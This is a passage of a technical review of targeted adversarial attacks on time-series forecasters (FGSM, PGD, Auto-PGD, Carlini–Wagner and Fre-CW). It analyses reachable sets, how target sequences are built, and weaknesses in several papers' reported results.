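In the linear example of the previous section, the forecaster has the weight rows $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and the budget is 0.1. Suppose the attacker wants both forecast steps to rise by 0.02. The gradient is negative for all three inputs, so targeted FGSM adds 0.1 to each of them. Both forecast steps then rise by 0.1 and end 0.08 above the target. The MSE to the target grows from 0.0004 to 0.0064, which puts the forecast four times as far from the target as it was before the attack. In this example, targeted FGSM does worse than no attack whenever the target is a uniform rise of less than 0.05.

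Govindarajulu and colleagues observed this failure with LSTM forecasters trained on Google share prices and household electricity use. One of their attacks was meant to cap the forecasts at a threshold during a chosen period. On the share data, PGD held the forecasts at the threshold, but FGSM pushed them down. The researchers attribute this to FGSM's single step, which performs poorly when the target is close to the original forecast. When the goal was to shift all forecasts up or down with a small budget, FGSM did about as well as PGD on the share data, as one would expect when the target is too far away to overshoot.

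Taking several short steps reduces the problem. In the linear example, BIM with steps of 0.01 raises both outputs by 0.01 each time, reaches the target after two steps and stops there because the gradient is zero. But a fixed step size limits how precisely the attack can hit the target. If the attacker wants a rise of 0.025, the forecast keeps alternating between rises of 0.02 and 0.03.

The step also shrinks as the forecast approaches the target if it uses the gradient itself and not just its sign. Feng and colleagues and Govindarajulu and colleagues both print targeted PGD in this form, with the raw gradient multiplied by $\varepsilon$. Progress can be very slow, however. In the linear example with a target 0.02 above the clean forecast, the first step covers less than a tenth of the distance. Two papers that report "PGD" may therefore have used methods that behave quite differently after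 the same number of iterations.

### Adapting the step size

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to test image classifiers. They found that ordinary PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations for most step sizes, so the number of iterations is a poor indicator of an attack's strength. Govindarajulu and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to forecasting by making it minimise the loss between the forecast and a target sequence.

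Each iteration has two parts. The first is an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta$, and the second mixes in the previous movement as momentum:

$$\begin{aligned}
z^{k+1} &= P\big(x^k - \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^k), y'))\big)\\
x^{k+1} &= P\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

$P$ clips the input to keep it within the budget, and the L-infinity version uses the sign function. The weights 0.75 and 0.25 come from Croce and Hein. The momentum term damps the back-and-forth movement when successive steps point in opposite directions.

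The algorithm also stores the input with the lowest loss so far, starting with the clean input, so the attack can never return a forecast further from the target than the clean forecast.

The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole permitted range at once. In a run of 100 iterations, the algorithm checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check reduced the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best input found so far. This schedule lets the search explore the permitted range early, then take smaller steps so that the forecast can settle close to the target.

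Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The evidence that it improves on PGD in forecasting is weaker. In Govindarajulu and colleagues' plots, the forecasts under PGD and Auto-PGD overlap. Their statistic for how far an attack shifts the distribution of forecast errors is identical for the two methods in every test on the share data, and differs by at most 0.004 on the electricity data. These models took only five past time steps as input and predicted one value, so ordinary PGD had probably found the best attack. A forecaster with hundreds of outputs would be a better test.

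Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the stored best point would have helped there. They ran PGD with a fixed step for 300 iterations and measured what fraction of the clean forecast's distance to the target the attack removed. For targets that differ from the clean forecast only in the last quarter of the horizon, the average was 0.29 on the pretrained forecaster TimesFM, but $-3.8$ on TimeMoE and $-6.2$ on UniTS, whose forecasts ended about 4.8 and 7.2 times as far from the target as they had started. Leaving the input unchanged would have scored zero, so the negative scores show that the optimiser failed and are weak evidence that TimeMoE and UniTS resist such attacks.

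Zhang and colleagues also found that targeted attacks stopped improving beyond a certain budget and sometimes got worse, which they attribute to oversteering. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get worse, and any decline must come from the search for a perturbation.

### Targets that no perturbation can reach

Even a perfect optimiser may be unable to hit the target. In the linear example, a perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2, \delta_3)$ moves the two forecast steps by

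$$v_1 = 0.6\,\delta_1 + 0.3\,\delta_2 + 0.1\,\delta_3, \qquad v_2 = 0.5\,\delta_1 + 0.3\,\delta_2 + 0.2\,\delta_3.$$

If the attacker wants both steps to rise by 0.1, raising every input by 0.1 achieves this exactly. Now suppose the attacker wants the first step to rise by 0.1 and the second to fall by 0.1. Subtracting the two equations gives

$$v_1 - v_2 = 0.1\,(\delta_1 - \delta_3).$$

With a budget of 0.1, $\delta_1 - \delta_3$ is at most 0.2, so the two shifts can differ by at most 0.02, but the attacker wanted a difference of 0.2. The table gives the best attack for both targets and for a third that raises only the first step.

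| Desired shift | Best possible shift | MSE to target before | MSE to target after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(+0.1, +0.1)$ | $(+0.100, +0.100)$ | 0.0100 | 0 |
| $(+0.1, 0)$ | $(+0.060, +0.040)$ | 0.0050 | 0.0016 |
| $(+0.1, -0.1)$ | $(+0.018, -0.002)$ | 0.0100 | 0.0082 |

The best perturbation for the last target is about $(0.097, -0.1, -0.1)$. FGSM could not have produced it because the first entry is below the limit of 0.1. FGSM reduces the MSE only to 0.0097. Reaching this target exactly would require a budget of 1.1, eleven times as large.

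In general, the attacker can produce only the forecasts in the reachable set

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, f(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

No attack with that budget can bring the forecast closer to the target than the nearest point of the reachable set, whatever optimiser it uses. The permitted inputs form a cube, which is a simple zonotope. A zonotope $\langle c, G\rangle$ consists of a centre $c$ plus the columns of a matrix $G$, each multiplied by any number between $-1$ and $1$. The cube has centre $x$ and $G = \varepsilon I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard rule that a matrix $W$ maps $\langle c, G\rangle$ to $\langle Wc, WG\rangle$. For a linear forecaster with matrix $W$, the reachable set is therefore the zonotope with centre $f(x)$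 and matrix $\varepsilon W$.

In the example, this set is a narrow hexagon centred on the clean forecast. Each forecast step on its own can move by anything from $-0.1$ to $+0.1$, but the attacker can reach only 13% of the square formed by combining the two ranges. The individual ranges can therefore greatly overstate what a targeted attack can do.

The hexagon is narrow because the two rows of $W$ are so similar that most perturbations move both forecast steps in the same direction. With an L2 budget, the set would be an ellipse with axes proportional to the singular values of $W$, about 0.91 and 0.09. The forecast could then move about ten times as far with both steps going in the same direction as with the steps going in opposite directions.

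Neighbouring steps of a real forecast also tend to depend on similar inputs, which may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found it easier to change a whole forecast than a section of it. On TimesFM, where PGD worked well, the attack removed 58% to 80% of the distance to targets that rescaled, flipped or tilted the whole forecast, but only 27% to 29% when the target changed one quarter of it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the models smoothing over context, which makes it hard to alter one region without disturbing the rest.

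### Limits set by the model and by the budget

Alfeld and colleagues separate two reasons why a target may be out of reach. In their first example, a forecaster uses Monday's and Tuesday's values to predict the next three days. Each prediction is 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value of the day before that. An attacker cannot produce the forecast $(1, 10, 10)$ with any budget, because a forecast of 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday implies $0.5 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 4.4$ for Friday. The attacker controls only two input values, which is not enough to set three forecasts independently. The closest forecast the model can produce is about $(-1.1, 11.7, 6.5)$, and they call its distance from the target the attacker's disappointment.

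The budget can keep the attacker from getting even that close. Alfeld and colleagues fitted a model that predicts ten days of US natural gas prices from the previous five. One simulated attacker wanted price spikes on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips on the same days. Both could only raise past values, by a total of 0.1. The first attacker produced both spikes and came very close to the best forecast the model allows. The second produced the later dip but largely missed the earlier one. The model could have produced the earlier dip from other inputs, but the constraint on the perturbation ruled them out.

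They also compared exact optimisation with simpler methods. Across 1,000 randomly generated models, each with one random target, the optimal attack came considerably closer to the target than the best of 100 random perturbations. A greedy method that adjusted one past value at a time did only slightly better than the random search. On natural gas prices, with a range of targets, the gap between random and optimal attacks narrowed as the budget shrank, because a smaller budget left less room to improve on a random perturbation.

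The perturbation budget needed to approach a target can vary widely between neural networks. In Heinrich and colleagues' wind power examples, a budget of 0.15 was enough for a network that takes weather maps as input, while an LSTM for single wind farms needed 3.0. They suspect the difference arises because the maps contain far more inputs.

An attacker who needs only one feature of the forecast has a better chance, because reaching any one of many acceptable sequences is enough. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) attacks the slope of a stock forecast from N-HiTS, a neural forecaster trained on more than 300 stock recordings, and leaves the level and individual values free. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) changes the observations given to the AI weather model GenCast so that it predicts extreme events that do not exist or misses real ones. Other attackers specify the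 full outcome. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) report weather forecasts that closely follow predefined targets even when the perturbation is restricted.

### How close an attack comes to the limit

For a nonlinear network, the reachable set has no simple formula. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) notes that proving even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so it approximates the set. It passes a zonotope of inputs through the network layer by layer and returns either a set that contains every reachable output or one that contains only reachable outputs. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) also works layer by layer, for networks that predict numerical values from time series. If a target lies outside a set that contains every reachable output, no attack within the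 budget can reach it. A failed PGD attack does not prove that the target is unreachable, because a better search might have succeeded.

Feng and colleagues attacked DLinear with FGSM and PGD, using a budget of 0.25 and a target about a tenth above the true future. On ETTh1, the MAE between forecast and target was 0.403 before the attack, 0.342 after FGSM and 0.336 after PGD, so most of the distance remained. These figures alone do not show whether the budget or the optimiser kept the forecast from getting closer to the target.

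PGD's optimisation looks suspect on the Electricity data. It left an MSE of 0.110 to the target, compared with 0.101 for FGSM, although PGD's MAE was lower. DLinear is linear, so the targeted problem has no false minima where PGD could get stuck. PGD must have stopped too early, aimed at a different loss or worked within a tighter limit than FGSM. Feng and colleagues' method, which optimises the perturbed input directly, came closer to the target on both datasets with the same stated budget, so PGD had not come as close as possible.

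## Optimising the input directly, with a frequency loss

FGSM and PGD move the input along the gradient by steps of a prescribed size. An attacker can instead use a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a loss over the values in the perturbed window. Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked image classifiers this way in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In August 2025 Feng and colleagues introduced Fre-CW, which adapts the attack to forecasting and adds a loss computed on frequencies.

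### The original attack on classifiers

Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier output a chosen class $t$. Optimisers handle this requirement badly, because the class changes abruptly. They therefore replaced it with a function that is positive while the classifier prefers another class and zero once $t$ has the highest score:

$$\phi(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

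Here $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. If the target class scores 2 and its strongest rival scores 5, $\phi$ is 3. The attack then minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \phi(x+\delta).$$

Once the target class has the highest score, only the size term remains, so the optimiser shrinks the perturbation until the image is back at the decision boundary. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image never leaves its original class, and if it is too large, the optimiser moves toward the target class with little weight on the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest $c$ that still succeeded, using 20 rounds of binary search. Each round ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser, which scales each variable's step using running averages of its past gradients.

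They tried seven versions of $\phi$. The worst, the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had favoured, needed perturbations about three times as large as the best. Its gradient is tiny near the clean image and much larger near the adversarial one, so no single $c$ balances the two terms throughout the search.

Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this by writing each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies in that range, and optimising $w$. They warned that clipping the image after every step can disturb optimisers with momentum, because it changes the point from which the next step starts. With their best $\phi$, however, the average L2 size of the perturbation was similar for both methods, at 3.41 with clipping and 3.47 with the substitution.

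The attack became well known because it broke defensive distillation, succeeding on every image tested. That defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### A target sequence in place of a class

Feng and colleagues replace $\phi$ with the mean squared error between the attacked forecast and the target sequence $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}} = \|\delta\|_2 + \mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y'\big).$$

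They drop the $\tanh$ substitution, since a standardised time series has no fixed range, and instead clip the input after each step to keep it within the perturbation budget. They also drop the constant $c$, because the original method for choosing it requires knowing whether an attack has succeeded, and forecasting has no decision boundary that defines success.

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) had earlier solved that problem differently in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*. They minimised the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times the distance to a target, ran the attack with several values of $c$, and chose one that kept the perturbation within the budget. Their forecasters output probability distributions, but the objective has the same structure, so Feng and colleagues are wrong to say that nobody had explored such methods in forecasting.

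Clipping already enforces the budget, so the size penalty is unnecessary, and it can keep the forecast from reaching the target. In the linear example of the previous sections, raising all three inputs by 0.1 moves both forecast steps onto a target 0.1 above the clean forecast. This reduces the MSE by 0.01 but adds 0.17 to $\|\delta\|_2$. The printed loss is lowest when the input is unchanged. Even with a squared norm, as in the original attack, the forecast would rise by only about 0.03.

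The same arithmetic applies to the benchmarks. PatchTST's clean forecasts on ETTh1 have an MSE of 0.386 to the target, so a perturbation with an L2 norm above 0.386 cannot reduce the loss of an average window. Spread evenly over 672 input values, that is about 0.015 per value, compared with a budget of 0.25. In the published results, the attack beats FGSM, which uses the whole budget, and it is hard to believe that such small changes could do that. The code therefore probably gives the penalty a smaller weight than the formula does, for example by averaging it over the inputs. This inference matters for the non-targeted results below.

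### The discrete Fourier transform

A time series can be described by its value at each step or as a sum of waves. The discrete Fourier transform converts the first description into the second. For a sequence $y_0, \dots, y_{T-1}$ it computes

$$F_k = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t \, e^{-2\pi j k t / T}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, T-1,$$

where $j$ is the imaginary unit. Each $F_k$ is a complex number that describes a wave completing $k$ cycles over the sequence. Its magnitude $|F_k|$ gives the strength of the wave and its angle, the phase, gives the timing. $F_0$ is the sum of all the values. The sequence $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ completes one cycle in four steps, and its transform is $(0, 2, 0, 2)$. The last entry mirrors the second, as always happens with real-valued data. The full list of $F_k$ is the spectrum, and an inverse transform recovers the original sequence from it without loss.

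A loss on the spectrum is useful only if it ranks forecasts differently from a loss on the values themselves. An, You and colleagues (2025) show in *FreDN*, a paper on training forecasters, that squared error does not. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of squared magnitudes in the spectrum equals the sum of squared values up to a constant, so a squared loss on frequencies is just the ordinary MSE rescaled. Absolute error does make a difference, as three invented error sequences show:

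| Forecast error | MSE | MAE | Sum of $\lvert F_k\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.2, 0, 0, 0)$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

All three have the same MSE. The single spike has the lowest MAE, but it has the highest spectral loss because it contains every frequency. The spectral loss is lower for errors concentrated in a few frequencies, and it does not depend on whether those frequencies are low or high. A constant offset therefore has the same spectral loss as the fastest possible oscillation.

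The gradient of the MAE at each forecast step depends only on the error at that step, whereas the gradient of the absolute error on the spectrum links all the steps. An and colleagues show that every frequency contributes a wave of equal strength to this second gradient. Each wave extends over the whole horizon, so an error at one step affects the correction at all the others.

### Fre-CW step by step

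The algorithm takes a forecaster $f$, a window $x$, a target $y'$, a budget $\varepsilon$, a number of iterations and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It begins with the unaltered window, $x_{\text{adv}} = x$, and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the time loss, $\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_2 + \mathrm{MSE}(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y')$.
2. Transform the clean window, the perturbed window, the attacked forecast and the target, and normalise the four spectra.
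3. Compute the frequency loss from the normalised spectra, which the formula writes as $\mathcal{F}(\cdot)$:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \big|\mathcal{F}(x_{\text{adv}}) - \mathcal{F}(x)\big| + \big|\mathcal{F}(f(x_{\text{adv}})) - \mathcal{F}(y')\big|.$$
4. Combine the two as $\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}$.
5. Update $x_{\text{adv}}$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}$. The pseudocode has "argmin" here, which in practice must mean a step with Adam.
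6. Clip $x_{\text{adv}}$ so that it stays within the budget around $x$.

After the last iteration the algorithm returns the current $x_{\text{adv}}$. Unlike Auto-PGD, it does not store the best input found along the way. With $\alpha = 0$ it reduces to the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack.

The paper gives two versions of the frequency loss. In the numbered equation, the second term compares the attacked forecast with the spectrum of the clean forecast, $\mathcal{F}(f(x))$, not that of the target. Minimising that term would keep the forecast close to the clean one and work against the attack. The equation is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text and the algorithm both use the target, and Fre-CW's forecasts end up closer to the target than those of the plain Carlini–Wagner attack.

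The budget is also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues define it with the L2 norm, but their FGSM formula changes every value by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and a window of 96 steps and seven variables, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 6.5, which is 26 times the stated limit. The clipping step presumably applies an L-infinity limit to each value.

They also don't define how they normalise the spectra. If they standardise each spectrum by its own mean and spread, a forecast with the right shape but twice the right amplitude would have zero frequency loss, and only the time loss would correct its amplitude.

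The frequency loss closely resembles one developed for training forecasters. *FreDF* (2024) introduced the absolute difference between the spectra of the forecast and the true future, and its weighted sum with a time-domain loss. It also gave the same reason for using absolute error, that low frequencies have much larger amplitudes and would dominate a squared loss. Feng and colleagues do not cite it. They add the first term, which applies the same measure to the perturbation.

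They do repeat *FreDF*'s argument that the transform bypasses autocorrelation, the dependence of each value on earlier ones. On weather data, *FreDF* found that about 37.5% of the partial correlations between future steps exceeded 0.3, while only 3.6% of those between frequencies exceeded 0.1. An and colleagues object that a linear transform preserves the correlation structure of the errors, and that orthogonal waves separate frequencies without decorrelating them. This dispute has little bearing on an attack. Autocorrelation is a problem for *FreDF* because it biases the estimate of what will happen next, but an attacker has already fixed the target and has nothing to estimate. If the frequency loss helps an attacker, it must be by improving the search.

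### The targeted results

Feng and colleagues attacked PatchTST and DLinear on the four ETT datasets, Weather and Electricity, with a horizon of 96 steps and a budget of 0.25. The target was the true future raised by 10% of its absolute value at every step, a choice with consequences of its own. Both optimisation-based attacks took up to 100 Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.01. Since Adam moves each value by roughly the learning rate when the gradient is steady, an input could reach the limit in about 25 steps and had ample time to turn back. The figures are the MAE between forecast and target, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

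| Dataset | PatchTST, no attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Fre-CW | DLinear, no attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.336 | 0.331 | 0.316 |
| ETTh2 | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.345 | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.244 |
| ETTm1 | 0.358 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.358 | 0.267 | 0.239 | 0.228 |
| ETTm2 | 0.280 | 0.221 | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.266 | 0.185 | 0.163 | 0.154 |
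| Weather | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.121 | 0.120 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.255 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.151 |

Fre-CW came closest to the target in all twelve cases, by both MSE and MAE. On average across these cases, about 70% of its advantage over PGD came from switching to Carlini–Wagner, and the rest came from adding the frequency loss. On ETTm1 with PatchTST, for example, the switch reduced the MAE by 0.052, and the frequency loss reduced it by another 0.012.

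The paper's discussion of the results overstates the importance of the frequency loss on ETTm1. It says the loss reduces MAE by 0.009 and MSE by 0.014 on that dataset, and calls this comparable to the gap between PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Those numbers are from ETTh1, where the gain from the frequency loss and the gap between the two attacks are about equal. On ETTm1, the gap is more than four times as large as the gain.

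Varying the weight $\alpha$ gives some evidence that combining the losses helps. On ETTh1, the attack grew stronger as $\alpha$ rose from 0, was usually strongest between 0.5 and 0.7, and then weakened. For the main results, Feng and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 but do not explain how. If they picked the best value for each dataset on the test windows, they compared the best of four Fre-CW results with a single Carlini–Wagner result. That alone could explain a lead as small as Fre-CW's 0.001 on Weather with DLinear.

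In the ETTh1 experiments, Fre-CW's lead over Carlini–Wagner first grew and then shrank as the budget $\varepsilon$ increased. Feng and colleagues suggest that small budgets leave too little room to optimise high frequencies and that large ones let both attacks approach their best result. A simpler explanation for the small lead at small budgets is that clipping sets most inputs to the limit whichever loss the attacker uses.

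### Whether PGD had a fair chance

Feng and colleagues report the number of iterations and the learning rate only for Carlini–Wagner and Fre-CW. They don't give the number of steps or the step size for PGD, so the comparison may reflect unequal optimisation effort. On ETTh1 with PatchTST, PGD's MAE of 0.357 barely improves on the 0.359 that FGSM achieved in one step.

On DLinear, where the targeted problem is convex, both PGD and Carlini–Wagner stopped short of the minimum. On ETTm1, the MSE to the target was 0.196 after PGD, 0.169 after Carlini–Wagner and 0.161 after Fre-CW. A frequency loss can't lower the minimum MSE. It may have helped Adam approach that minimum faster, or it may have outweighed the size penalty, which keeps Carlini–Wagner from reaching it. Running Adam on the MSE alone, with clipping and no size penalty, would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include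 that baseline.

### The non-targeted results

Feng and colleagues also ran a non-targeted version of the attack on PatchTST. It maximises the forecast's distance from the true future, so higher values mean a stronger attack.

| | ETTh1 MAE | ETTh1 MSE | ETTh2 MAE | ETTh2 MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.405 | 0.382 | 0.336 | 0.274 |
| FGSM | 0.517 | 0.520 | 0.488 | 0.438 |
| PGD | 0.531 | 0.574 | 0.514 | 0.461 |
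| Carlini–Wagner | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.534 | 0.499 |
| Fre-CW | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.552 | 0.523 |

They conclude that both of their attacks outperform the baselines, but this is true only on ETTh2. On ETTh1, PGD raised the MAE to 0.531 and Fre-CW only to 0.498. Even FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, raised it more than Fre-CW did.

The size penalty could explain this, although no experiment tests it. The penalty pulls the input back toward its original values, which should weaken a non-targeted attack more than a targeted one, because the best non-targeted perturbation tends to use the full budget.

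The same penalty presumably applied on ETTh2, where Fre-CW won, so it can explain the ETTh1 result only if the datasets also differ in some relevant way. One plausible difference is that PatchTST seems more sensitive on ETTh2, where FGSM raised the MAE by 0.152, compared with 0.112 on ETTh1. A stronger gradient on ETTh2 would outweigh the penalty more easily. The two optimisers may also have reached different local maxima. Repeating the ETTh1 test without the penalty would show whether the penalty is responsible.

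### Stealth and earlier frequency-based attacks

Feng and colleagues support the claim that Fre-CW is harder to notice with plots of one ETTh2 sequence and its 30 strongest frequencies. Fre-CW's perturbed series has fewer small spikes than Carlini–Wagner's. They don't report the size or smoothness of the perturbations, for this sequence or averaged over a dataset, and they did not run a detector. The loss also doesn't guarantee smoothness, which some other attacks impose as a separate limit. It discourages isolated spikes, since these contain every frequency, but a rapid oscillation can produce as small a loss as a constant shift, as the error sequences above showed.

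*Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) used frequency analysis to strengthen attacks on time series before Feng and colleagues, who also believe their work is the first to do so. The 2022 paper built a single perturbation, mostly from frequencies already present in the data, that an attacker can add to any input at any time. Filtering out the perturbation would also remove the signal. The attack was tested on speech recognition and on unintended electromagnetic emissions. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (2025) used frequency analysis to design backdoor triggers for classifiers, which succeeded more than 90% of the time across five models and eight datasets. Neither paper attacked a forecasting model, so Feng and colleagues may still be the first to use frequency analysis to strengthen attacks on forecasting.

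### Frequency-based attacks in 2026

Fre-CW changes the values of the series and uses frequencies only in its loss. Later attacks change the frequencies themselves, which makes the budget harder to enforce. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes how a small edit to a few frequencies can produce large spikes when the spectrum is transformed back into a series. Its attack on classifiers therefore rescales each edit until the resulting series stays within an L-infinity limit. Fre-CW avoids this problem because it clips the values directly.

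*TSFAdv* (ICML 2026) attacks forecasters by editing the frequencies of their input, without access to the models' gradients. It examines how sensitive a model is to changes in the magnitude and phase of different frequencies, then uses the result to guide a search limited to 200 queries. Across seven architectures, it reports median improvements of 38.78% in dynamic time warping distance, which compares two sequences after stretching them in time to align, and 26.47% in slope misalignment error. It uses these measures because it considers pointwise errors ambiguous, so its gains can't be compared directly with Fre-CW's MAE and MSE.

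## How the target sequence is chosen

The attacks in the last two sections take the target sequence $y'$ as given. Researchers have built that sequence in different ways, and the choice affects how hard the target is to reach and what the attacker gains by reaching it. Most targets are transformations of a base sequence $b$, which is either the true future or the clean forecast.

### Shifts, caps and time windows

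Govindarajulu and colleagues define three kinds of target. The first is directional and moves the whole sequence up or down:

$$y'_h = b_h + \alpha\,|b_h|.$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the target up and a negative one moves it down. The absolute value is needed because multiplying by a factor such as 1.1 would raise positive values but lower negative ones.

The targets this formula gives depend on how the data are scaled. Govindarajulu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $+1$ or $-1$. If their normalised values run from 0 to 1, the upward target doubles every value and the downward target is zero throughout. Standardised data are negative wherever a variable is below its training mean, so the upward target doubles the values above the mean and sets the rest to the mean. A small perturbation will rarely move a forecast that far, so these targets mainly set the direction in which the optimiser pushes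 the forecast.

Feng and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$ on standardised data, so the target differs from the true value by a tenth of that value's distance from the mean. Suppose a transformer's oil temperature has a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C (invented figures). A true value of 36 °C gives a target of 37.6 °C, 4 °C gives 5.6 °C, and 20 °C stays at 20 °C. When the temperature is near average, the target hardly differs from the truth.

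The second kind of target limits the amplitude. Govindarajulu and colleagues write it as $\lim(\tau, y)$, and their plots show forecasts clipped to a threshold, which corresponds to

$$y'_h = \min(b_h, \tau).$$

The target equals the base sequence wherever the base sequence is already below a threshold, which is 0.9 for Google's share price and 0.2 for household electricity use. An attacker could use such a target to hide an expected peak.

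The third kind of target applies a shift or a cap only between two time steps and keeps the base sequence everywhere else. Govindarajulu and colleagues used windows of 50 steps. Their models predict one value at a time, which makes such a target easier to reach. The 50 steps are 50 separate forecasts, each with its own perturbed input, and the attacker preserves the remaining forecasts by leaving their inputs alone. With a model that predicts the whole horizon at once, a single perturbation has to change the forecast at some steps while preserving it at the others.

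They also argue that targeted attacks are harder to detect because such attacks change the distribution of forecast errors less. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For PGD on the share data with a budget of 0.1, the statistic was 0.676 when the target raised all forecasts, 0.113 for the cap, 0.137 for a rise within the time window and 0.044 for a cap within the window. For non-targeted PGD it was 0.959. Much of this difference reflects how many forecasts the attacker left unchanged. The test data cover one year, or about 250 trading days, so a target that changes 50 forecasts cannot raise the statistic much above 0.2, even if the attack is crude.

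### Transforming the whole forecast

Zhang and colleagues build all their targets from the clean forecast $\hat y$ with one formula:

$$y'_h = a\,\hat y_h + c(h).$$

With $c = 0$, a positive $a$ rescales the forecast and a negative $a$ flips it. With $a = 1$ and $c(h) = \beta h$, the target drifts steadily away from the forecast. A local offset also has $a = 1$, but $c$ is nonzero only at selected steps. Zhang and colleagues wanted targets that stay related to the original forecast because, they argue, real attackers often prefer subtle, systematic deviations. They also wanted to control the target's distance from the forecast.

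The table shows the targets that both groups of formulas produce from an invented base sequence, $(-1.0, -0.5, 0.5, 2.0)$. The last column is the MAE between each target and the base.

| Target | Rule | Resulting sequence | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight rise | $b + 0.1\lvert b\rvert$ | $(-0.9, -0.45, 0.55, 2.2)$ | 0.10 |
| Full rise | $b + \lvert b\rvert$ | $(0, 0, 1.0, 4.0)$ | 1.00 |
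| Cap | $\min(b, 0.9)$ | $(-1.0, -0.5, 0.5, 0.9)$ | 0.28 |
| Full rise in a time window | $b + \lvert b\rvert$ at steps 3 and 4 | $(-1.0, -0.5, 1.0, 4.0)$ | 0.63 |
| Halving | $0.5\,b$ | $(-0.5, -0.25, 0.25, 1.0)$ | 0.50 |
| Doubling | $2\,b$ | $(-2.0, -1.0, 1.0, 4.0)$ | 1.00 |
| Flip | $-b$ | $(1.0, 0.5, -0.5, -2.0)$ | 2.00 |
| Drift | $b + 0.1h$ | $(-0.9, -0.3, 0.8, 2.4)$ | 0.25 |
| Local offset | $b + 0.5$ at step 4 | $(-1.0, -0.5, 0.5, 2.5)$ | 0.13 |

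The flip target is 20 times as far from the base as the slight-rise target, so the error to a target means little unless you know how far that target was from the base.

The effects of scaling and flipping also depend on where zero is. Flipping standardised data turns peaks into troughs, but flipping raw counts such as daily births, one of the series Zhang and colleagues forecast, would produce negative numbers, which anyone looking at the forecast would notice.

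### Fixed shapes, weights and standard goals

Some targets have no base sequence. Heinrich and colleagues used fixed shapes in which wind power rises, falls, stays constant or zigzags. They included the zigzag to test how arbitrarily an attacker can steer the forecast. The attacker can specify such targets without knowing the truth or the forecast. However, the difficulty of reaching a given target varies from window to window. If the wind is picking up anyway, the clean forecast may already be close to the rising target.

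Alfeld and colleagues let the attacker specify which steps matter. Their natural gas target is zero on eight of ten days and 0.15 on the fifth and tenth, with prices centred on their mean, and the attacker who wants dips uses $-0.15$. The attack minimises a weighted squared error,

$$\sum_{h} w_h\,(\hat y_h - y'_h)^2,$$

with weights of 1.0 on the important days and 0.1 on the rest. Without weights, an attacker who cares about two days still has to name a value for all ten, and the optimiser will work just as hard on the eight that don't matter. The printed weights favour the first and tenth days, which is presumably a numbering slip. If the code had the same slip, it would help explain why the attacker who wanted dips largely missed the one on the fifth day.

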